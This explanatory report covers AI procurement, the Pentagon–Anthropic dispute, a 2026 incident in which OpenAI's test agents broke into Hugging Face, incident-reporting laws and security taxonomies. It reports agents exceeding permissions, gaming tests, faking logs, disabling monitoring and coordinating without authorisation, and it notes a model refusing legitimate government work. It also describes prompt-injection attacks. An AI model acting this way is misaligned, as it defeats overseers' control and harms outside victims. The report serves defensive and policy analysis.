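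OMB wants agencies to plan for the end of a contract from the start. Contracts must protect against lock-in, where leaving a vendor becomes too expensive. For example, they can give the agency the right to move data and models elsewhere, or require the old vendor to help train the new one. Agencies should also decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, such as higher costs or worse performance.

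To switch vendors, the benefits agency would need more than a copy of the data. Its staff may have spent months adjusting instructions, permissions and filters to suit one model, and these may not work with another. The new system would also need its own authorisation and security tests. If both vendors described permissions and logged actions in the same format, the agency could at least reuse its list of what the agent may do and compare the new agent's behaviour with the old one's.

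Agencies had to replace an AI supplier at short notice in 2026. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. The Department of Health and Human Services announced it would disable its Claude service, and on 2 March it told staff to identify what depended on Claude and find alternatives. The National Nuclear Security Administration had teams pause work it funded that used Anthropic's models. A sudden switch may be only a nuisance for a chatbot that summarises documents, but if the benefits agency had to switch off its agent overnight, people could wait longer for money they need for rent.

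### Practice in Britain and the EU

The EU puts more of the legal burden on the company that provides the system. Its AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Once the Act's postponed duties take effect, providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and achieve an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Until then, public buyers can use voluntary model contract clauses, which come in a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems.

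Britain has no comparable AI law. Public bodies rely on general procurement law and government guidance, and central government departments are supposed to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. Claimants can learn from such a record that an agent handles their forms, but a department would be unwise to publish details of its security tests. A British or European buyer can also write ETSI's baseline into a contract.

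Neither American nor European rules set a pass mark for resistance to prompt injection. American agencies have stronger instructions to test the product, while European agencies will be able to rely more on the provider's legal duties and documentation. Alder could satisfy both sets of rules, but it would need different paperwork for each, and the benefits agencies might still disagree about whether its agent was secure enough.

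### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon applied a security label, "supply chain risk", to Anthropic, which had refused its contract terms. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and Claude was authorised at FedRAMP's High level in June 2025. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

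In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

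The Pentagon then sent Anthropic two letters, each citing a different law, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The first law, section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, defines supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, plant unwanted functions in it or otherwise undermine it. The second, section 4713 of the title on public contracts, refers to "any person" instead of "an adversary". A supplier could therefore be a supply chain risk under one law and not under the other.

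The Pentagon argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto", and later said its leaders had expected the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also warned that Anthropic could alter or disable the model during an operation. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. It argues that a supplier can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

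Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. It said its restrictions were purely contractual, since it had no technical means of enforcing them. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It sued over both designations, claiming the government was punishing it for its views.

The courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under section 3252. She found that the law was aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a company openly insisting on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules by taking the risk assessment from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence.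 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, left the other designation in place. In April the judges refused to suspend it and listed what counts as a supply chain risk among the case's "novel and difficult questions", in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority also rejected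 the claim of retaliation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

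A common framework could have settled some of the factual questions. Michael had warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off, but Anthropic showed during the lawsuit that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then relied instead on the risk that a future version might arrive "poisoned". A standard disclosure of who can change, monitor or disable a deployed model would have settled the shutdown question before anyone signed a contract. A poisoned update is a risk with any supplier, and testing each update before deployment can reduce it, though a well-hidden flaw might go undetected.

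The majority's worry about models that stop working has some basis, since the CDC's experience shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work. The Pentagon could test for this by giving each new version a set of realistic tasks and counting the refusals. A security test could not settle whether a company may sell the military a model and forbid its use in autonomous weapons. That dispute is about who controls the technology, and it could continue even if Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed on every fact about Claude.

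*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what could make them a supply chain risk. A company that wants to limit how an agency uses its model can't be sure whether officials will negotiate over the limit or treat it as a threat to security.

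## What goes wrong when an AI security incident involves several organisations?

An attack involving an AI system usually leaves evidence with several organisations. The developer knows how the model tends to behave, the deployer has records of what it did, and the victim can see the damage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI took another four days to connect the intrusion to its agents.

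### Who does what in a response

Responders have to detect an incident, contain it, investigate it, notify the people affected and recover. The stages overlap, and responders often have to go back to an earlier one when they find something new. If a benefits agency's AI agent obeyed a hidden instruction in a doctor's letter and stole patient records from a hospital, the work might divide like this:

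| Stage | Developer | Deployer (the agency) | Victim (the hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Spots odd behaviour across its customers | Notices unusual actions in the agent's logs | Notices an unknown visitor in its records system |
| Contain | Blocks the instruction or withdraws the model | Switches off the agent and its access | Closes the account the agent used |
| Investigate | Reproduces the model's behaviour | Preserves the letter and the logs | Works out which records the agent copied |
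| Notify | Warns other customers | Tells the developer, the hospital and any regulator | Tells patients and the data protection authority |
| Recover | Adds safeguards and repeats its tests | Restores the service with fewer permissions | Replaces passwords and checks its records |

The agency can switch off its agent within minutes, but it can't tell whether the same letter would work on other customers' agents. The developer could find out from the letter and the logs, but they contain a claimant's medical details that the agency may not want to hand over. If the agency restores the system before anyone copies the logs, the developer may never learn what happened.

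In the July incident, OpenAI was both developer and deployer because it was running its own models in its own tests. It was also a victim. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Besides breaching Hugging Face, the agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used an account on another service that OpenAI hasn't named. JFrog had to fix flaws in its software package server, which OpenAI used.

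### How the July incident unfolded

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents tried to cheat by finding the test answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
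| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Another alert follows a server failure. OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder affected OpenAI's data |
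| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion, but different people received them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen an agent use it in May. The 27 June alert was about a scan of the internal network, which would look less alarming during a hacking test. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, though this is easier to see afterwards, when investigators know which alerts mattered.

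OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, three days before either knew that OpenAI's agents were the intruders. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. The companies compared these details and identified the agents as the intruders that day.

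If Hugging Face already had the server's name on 17 July, a routine exchange of such details could have revealed the source sooner. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July. The information sharing centre that the US government has proposed for AI could handle this kind of exchange.

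Containing the incident took longer than identifying it. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version of the model.

### Which public bodies knew

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by the time it went public on 16 July, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Neither company's statement names an agency. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, and *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented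 cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. These sources do not establish which agency, if any, was coordinating the government's response.

State governments then began asking their own questions. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

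California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures count the same kind of event, they support the state's claim that OpenAI misled the public. They are weaker evidence if investigators asked about every escape from a test and OpenAI published only those that reached another company. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer has identified.

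Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Either period leaves out the warnings in May and the response after 19 July. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report provides independent evidence of what the agents did, but the public still depends mainly on OpenAI to learn how its staff responded.

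### When AI tools refuse to help the victim

Hugging Face's responders had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. They first submitted the attacker's commands and code to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker.

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The responders advise other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one. Hugging Face has an interest in that advice because its business depends on people using downloadable models, but it also says the episode is not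 an argument against safety filters on commercial models.

The advice would be harder for a benefits agency to follow. It might lack the computing power or staff to run the model, and its rules might exclude Chinese software. It could instead ask a commercial provider to vet its responders in advance. OpenAI (2026) says it admitted Hugging Face to its programme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the incident.

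An agency that wanted to use models from several providers would have to apply to each one separately. If providers accepted one another's vetting, responders could switch models during an emergency. But an attacker who stole a responder's account would gain the same access to all of those providers' models.

### Which incidents the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 was the most obvious law to apply to the July incident. Since 1 January 2026 it has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The term covers four situations:

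- someone gains access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" results in actual harm; the law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour

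Short summaries of the law can make it sound broader than it is. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives "loss of control" as an example of a reportable incident without mentioning that it is reportable only if somebody is hurt. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* puts the rule on hacking more bluntly in a heading, "no harm, no need to report".

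At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". No one had reported a death or injury, and OpenAI and METR did not publish their reports until 16 days later. The law's clause on deception fits the incident most closely, because METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Whether the exclusion applies is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not the deception of its own staff. Even without the exclusion, the state would have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

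The legislature seems to have been thinking of products already in use. In its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it says that incident reporting helps people monitor the effects of AI after deployment, but OpenAI's agents were still being tested. Another part of SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries could alert the state to a dangerous testing programme, but they don't have to describe a particular break-in.

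Other reporting laws have different triggers, deadlines and recipients. CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, requires the organisation that suffers the attack to report it, while the AI laws place that duty mainly on the developer or provider.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cal OES; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | Yes, since January 2026 |
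| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for those models | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary; applies to companies that signed |
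| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | From December 2027 at the earliest |
| US CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Only once CISA's final rule takes effect; CISA had delayed the rule to at least May 2026 |

The EU code probably gave the strongest grounds for a report in July. It specifically mentions cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI signed it in 2025. But the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype, and the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market, so OpenAI could argue that the prototype was outside the rules. That argument would be harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, if it was on sale in Europe.

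The deadlines also depend on when a company "discovers" an incident. If the count starts on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident, a 72-hour report would be due on 23 July, a five-day report on 25 July and a 15-day report on 4 August. If it starts on 5 July, when OpenAI found that someone had compromised its own server, the 15-day report would have been due on 20 July, the day it learned about Hugging Face. A developer can miss a deadline if it waits until it understands an incident, but reporting every alert will send authorities a lot of false alarms.

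### Several reports for one event, or none

A more harmful version of the July incident would have required several reports. If the agents had shut down computers at a hospital group with sites in California and Germany, and a patient had died, OpenAI would probably have had 15 days to tell Cal OES. Under the EU code, it would have had two days to tell the AI Office. If patients' data had leaked in Germany, the hospital group would have had 72 hours to notify a data protection authority. CIRCIA could also require a report to CISA, and from January 2027 New York could require another.

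Each report would cover only part of the incident. The hospital group would know which machines had failed, but probably not which model had attacked them. OpenAI would have the agents' logs but no patient records. An official who had one report would need the other to understand the incident, and might have no way to find it.

SB 53 partly addresses duplicate reporting. Cal OES can designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. A developer could then follow the federal rule instead. CIRCIA probably wouldn't qualify, because it covers cyber incidents at critical infrastructure and not a model that deceives its developer.

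At the other extreme, a company may not have to report an incident at all. In the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents. They became public because a company chose to disclose them or a journalist found out.

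A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since an office that received a report of every failed escape attempt might overlook the serious ones. But the reporting threshold excludes a two-and-a-half-day intrusion by about 700 agents. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

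OpenAI had no reporting duty, but it now has to explain itself to the authorities through subpoenas and a lawsuit. This is slower than reporting and gives its lawyers more reason to control what it says. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. California's lawsuit instead relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It seeks $2,500 per violation, plus any profits from the alleged practices.

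### Response playbooks

A response playbook sets out in advance who should do what. CISA's January 2025 playbook on voluntary information sharing grew out of two exercises with companies and government agencies. It has a checklist of what to report and explains how CISA can pass warnings on. In July, Hugging Face could have followed it to send CISA the addresses and accounts the intruder had used. OpenAI might not have thought to use it in May or June, when its staff saw the problem as agents behaving oddly in a test.

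The Coalition for Secure AI's framework covers the response itself in more detail. It adapts NIST's general incident response guidance for AI systems and includes step-by-step playbooks for particular attacks. The framework would help the benefits agency decide which logs to save after a prompt injection, but it is less useful for deciding which of two companies should tell the public first.

Gekker and colleagues want playbooks that account for differences in AI supply chains and in how organisations deploy models. An agency that rents a model can ask the developer to block an attack for every customer. An agency that runs a downloaded model has to contain the attack on its own, and may have nobody to contact about flaws in the model. A developer testing its own model has all the logs but may not know that it has harmed an outsider. A single set of instructions would leave out something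 important for at least one of these organisations.

The consultancy Forrester recommends that, before a test begins, companies name an incident owner, set criteria for stopping the test and agree how to notify outsiders. Forrester is promoting its own security framework, but this advice fits the July incident well. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether to stop an evaluation meant to produce attacks. A written rule to stop if an agent scanned any network outside its assigned task would have made that decision easier.

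OpenAI has since begun rewriting its response plan. It explains in its technical report that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The new plan will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who can pause a test. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The plan also covers notifying affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves OpenAI to decide when that is.

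OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect a different one. As Boone notes, OpenAI also reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A playbook that starts with an automated alert therefore needs another trigger, such as a call from the victim.

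### Why many AI flaws don't fit CVE numbers

CVE numbers, the shared identifiers for software flaws, helped with part of the July incident. One of the flaws that the agents exploited in JFrog's server software is now listed as CVE-2026-66384, so other companies that use the software can look it up and check whether they need a fix. But publishing flaws can also help attackers. On 19 July the agents found a recently published flaw in Linux, retrieved code that exploited it and adapted the code to OpenAI's machines.

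It is harder to assign an identifying number to the models' own behaviour. OpenAI identifies four patterns that contributed to the incident: the agents cheated to earn rewards, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Another developer would benefit from knowing about these patterns, but a customer could not patch them, because none is a flaw in a particular version of a product.

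A CVE record normally identifies a product, the affected versions and, if possible, a fix, but a company that offers a model over the internet can change it without giving customers a new version number. Many models also share the same weakness, so if one agent sometimes follows hidden instructions, its competitors probably do too. Assigning a separate CVE number to every model and every wording of an attack would fill the database without giving defenders much useful information.

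The system works better when the flaw is in the software around a model. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft could fix how the product handled such emails, and the CVE number refers to that flaw, not to the model's general vulnerability to hidden instructions.

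Several projects have tried to fill the gap. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) gives its own identifiers to flaws in AI systems, including biased or unreliable behaviour that CVE wouldn't cover. MITRE's catalogue of general software weaknesses, CWE, now has an entry for failing to neutralise input that a program puts into a language model's prompt. The AI Incident Database assigns numbers to harmful events, mostly taken from news reports. MITRE also has a scheme for companies to share anonymised accounts of AI incidents.

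These projects number different things. A CWE entry helps a programmer avoid a type of mistake, an AVID identifier helps a deployer look up a flaw in a model, and an incident number lets people combine several accounts of one event. In July, an incident number could have linked Hugging Face's report to law enforcement, OpenAI's investigation and JFrog's repairs. But Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it, and OpenAI was investigating what looked like a separate problem on its own network, so they would probably have opened two numbers. Any such scheme would therefore need a way to merge duplicates.

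## Can one shared vocabulary replace or connect the existing ones?

Even with a shared incident number, Hugging Face and OpenAI might have described the July intrusion in different terms. One remedy is for everybody to adopt a single new taxonomy, such as the one Cisco published in December 2025. Another is to let organisations keep their own vocabularies and publish links between them. OWASP runs two projects of this kind. In April 2026 it also helped found MOSAIC, which coordinates the organisations that write AI security guidance.

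### Cisco's single taxonomy

Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework covers both harmful output and attacks on AI systems in one scheme. Chang and colleagues define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems against unauthorised use, loss of availability and loss of integrity throughout their life. They define AI safety as helping a system behave ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently, in line with human values. They combine the two because an attacker can use a security flaw to cause a safety problem, for example by making a chatbot write hate speech through prompt injection.

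The attack taxonomy has four levels, from the attacker's aim down to the exact method. The table below shows them for one attack, a disguised instruction in a CV.

| Level | Meaning | Entries | The CV attack |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Objective | What the attacker wants | 19 | Goal hijacking (OB-001) |
| Technique | How the attacker goes about it | 40 | Indirect prompt injection (AITech-1.2) |
| Subtechnique | A particular variant | 112 | Obfuscation (AISubtech-1.2.2) |
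| Procedure | The exact steps and tools | Not listed | Writing the instruction in Base64, a code that turns data into plain characters |

Cisco leaves procedures out of its catalogue because there are too many and they change too quickly. The other levels could make a contract more precise. An agency could ask a supplier to test its model for AITech-1.2 and all its subtechniques, instead of asking it to "red-team" the model. The agency could then reject a report that covered only instructions typed by the user.

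The numbering puts each technique under a single objective, although Chang and colleagues point out that many techniques serve several. For example, detection evasion is listed under "supply chain compromise" but helps with nearly every kind of attack. A team that cared mostly about privacy and chose its tests by objective could leave out detection evasion.

Cisco lists 22 supply chain threats separately. Seven involve model files and formats, such as a file that runs hidden code when someone loads it. Five involve tampering with a model or its training data, five involve compromised software packages or download sites, and five occur when the model runs. For each threat, Cisco gives the file types to check, the signs of an attack, a severity level and a countermeasure. Another list covers 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

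The list of harmful content has 25 types. Sixteen come under "safety harms and toxicity", which ranges from profanity to help with chemical and biological weapons. The others cover hacking, misinformation and unqualified advice, intellectual property, and privacy. A red team can combine this list with the attack taxonomy, for example by testing whether each known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) produces each type of content.

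The same 25 types also make up more than a fifth of the 112 subtechniques, though some of them fit poorly there. Cisco lists hallucination, where a model makes up facts, as a variant of an attack, even though it can happen without an attacker. An agency that counted incidents by Cisco's codes would record some ordinary errors under an attacker's objective.

### Is Cisco's framework more complete?

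Chang and colleagues argue that each earlier framework covers only part of the problem. They compare their own framework, Cisco's, with MITRE's ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists and a group of company guidelines across seven dimensions, including content safety, supply chains and systems with several agents. They give Cisco's framework a "yes" on all seven and none of the others more than one.

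The earlier frameworks are incomplete. NIST states that its terms aren't exhaustive, and a list of ten risks is bound to leave some out. The comparison is weaker evidence that Cisco has solved the problem, because Cisco sells security products and its researchers chose the dimensions and graded their own work. Most of the dimensions repeat the design goals of Cisco's framework, and the researchers don't explain how they separated "partial" from "yes". The comparison has no row for case studies of real attacks, which ATLAS has, or for controls. Cisco's first release lacks a full set of controls, though the company plans to add more.

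The comparison's "no" for ATLAS on tools and systems with several agents was soon out of date. By February 2026 ATLAS included attacks such as publishing a poisoned agent tool, according to Last Week in AI (2026), so "partial" would now be fairer. CoSAI's review, *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, also looks for gaps in frameworks from NIST, MITRE, OWASP and others. It isn't an independent check on Cisco's claim, because Cisco is a founding member of CoSAI (Venables, *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*).

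Two cases from earlier sections are harder to classify. If a spy breaks in and copies a developer's model weights, an analyst would naturally look under "model theft / extraction". The entries there cover rebuilding a model through queries, reconstructing its weights and recovering sensitive data. None clearly covers copying the file, so one analyst might choose "weight reconstruction" and another "credential theft", which falls under a different objective.

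The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face fit Cisco's framework even less well. Its objectives are all those of an attacker, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Its list of harmful content covers what a model produces, but the harm came from what the agents did. Cisco published the framework seven months before that incident and intends to keep extending it, including with a taxonomy for agents. Still, a "yes" on all seven dimensions didn't mean the framework had a category for every serious incident.

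Inconsistent labels are a more immediate problem for a shared vocabulary. Chang and colleagues use the code OB-005 for "System Manipulation" when discussing the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but for "Persistence" in their appendix, where it covers ways to keep a hold on a system over time. OB-002 means data theft in one passage and jailbreaking in the appendix. A buyer and a supplier could both cite OB-005 in a contract and mean different attacks. Cisco can easily correct the labels and keeps a current version of the taxonomy online, but contracts would still need to state which version they use.

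### How a crosswalk works

A crosswalk matches entries across existing frameworks without changing them. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) takes 51 vulnerabilities from four lists and shows which controls in 25 frameworks apply to each one. The frameworks include ATLAS, the EU AI Act and documents from NIST and ISO.

Suppose an agency's CV-screening agent has permission to email anyone. The agency's staff look up "excessive agency" in the crosswalk and find the related controls in ISO/IEC 27001, which they already follow. An existing rule on access rights may cover the agent, in which case they don't need a new one. Without the crosswalk, they would have to read both documents and match the risk to the controls themselves.

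The project also has a web tool that shows gaps in an organisation's coverage. Users select the frameworks they have implemented and get a score within a minute, according to Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, the project's guide from April 2026. The tool marks the score as "self-assessed" unless users upload results from security tests. A government buyer should give a self-assessed score little weight because it depends on what the organisation says it has done, though the gap list may still be useful to the organisation itself.

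Keeping the crosswalk current takes a lot of work. In April it had 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks, or up to 820 combinations to check. With 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks, there are up to 1,275. Not every framework applies to every list, but one combination can involve several controls.

The source lists also change. In August 2026, OWASP released a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications, with different rankings and wider coverage (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). Every mapping to the 2025 edition then needed a review. The crosswalk project automatically checks outside sources, including framework pages, every week and opens a task for its maintainers when it finds something new. Software can detect a changed clause, but an expert still has to decide whether the old match holds.

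### Linking standards through a hub

OWASP's crosswalk connects its own lists to other frameworks. It doesn't directly compare the EU AI Act with NIST's guidance, for example. To compare every framework with every other one, somebody would need a separate mapping for each pair:

number of pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Mapping 25 frameworks directly to one another takes 25 × 24 ÷ 2 = 300 mappings. If each framework instead links to a common hub, 25 sets of links are enough. Adding a 26th framework would take 25 new mappings under the pairwise method and one set of links under the hub method.

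OpenCRE is a hub of this kind. CRE stands for "common requirement enumeration", and each common requirement is a topic, such as when a website should log out an inactive user. OWASP explains that a section of a standard links to a topic, and through it to every other resource on that topic. The catalogue began with ordinary software security. According to OWASP's *OpenCRE*, it links documents such as NIST SP 800-53, the control catalogue behind FedRAMP assessments, and CWE, MITRE's list of software weaknesses. It now also covers AI security.

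OpenCRE's topics form a hierarchy, so a broad guide can link to a broad topic and a detailed rule to a narrow one, as Klein Breteler describes in *Improving OpenCRE*. People who write a standard or guide can put a link in their own text, and OpenCRE regularly scans for such links, according to *Get your project into OpenCRE today*. This spreads the maintenance among people who know the documents well, but it also makes OpenCRE dependent on their cooperation.

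Making 25 sets of links instead of 300 saves less work than it might seem to. Each set contains many links, since a standard may have hundreds of sections, and somebody has to define and maintain the hub's topics. Going from one standard to another through the hub also takes two links instead of one, which adds a chance of error. If 90% of links to the hub are correct and mistakes are independent, both links will be correct 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), compared with 90% for an equally accurate direct link.

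*Bridging Security & Privacy Standards* (Raichev, 2024) compares the two methods using two mappings between OWASP's maturity model for secure software and NIST's framework for secure development. One came from OpenCRE, and the other was made manually and approved by NIST. Raichev uses the comparison to illustrate OpenCRE's limitations, and recommends that experts review its mappings and that standards bodies help improve them. Raichev also warns that a mapping is a guideline and doesn't prove compliance. Raichev's employer makes a tool for managing security frameworks, so it could benefit from better mappings, but it has no obvious reason to understate what they prove.

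A mapping is more informative if it states how two passages are related. NIST runs a programme called OLIR that collects mappings between its documents and others. Contributors choose one of five relationships, according to *OLIR*, a page from an independent software project:

- equal
- subset
- superset
- intersects
- not related

They also rate the strength of the relationship from 1 to 10. An agency can use these labels to see when a control covers only part of what the agency needs. According to the page, OLIR has no automatic way to flag a mapping as out of date when one of the documents changes. NIST hopes such mappings will gradually link concepts from many sources into one consistent system.

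Accurate labels linking two passages to a hub don't always show how the passages relate to each other, because both can cover parts of the same topic without overlapping. For instance, one might deal with tampering before a model's release and the other with tampering afterwards. Both would be subsets of "tampering with models", but a company could follow one completely and do nothing that the other requires.

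### Following data poisoning through the links

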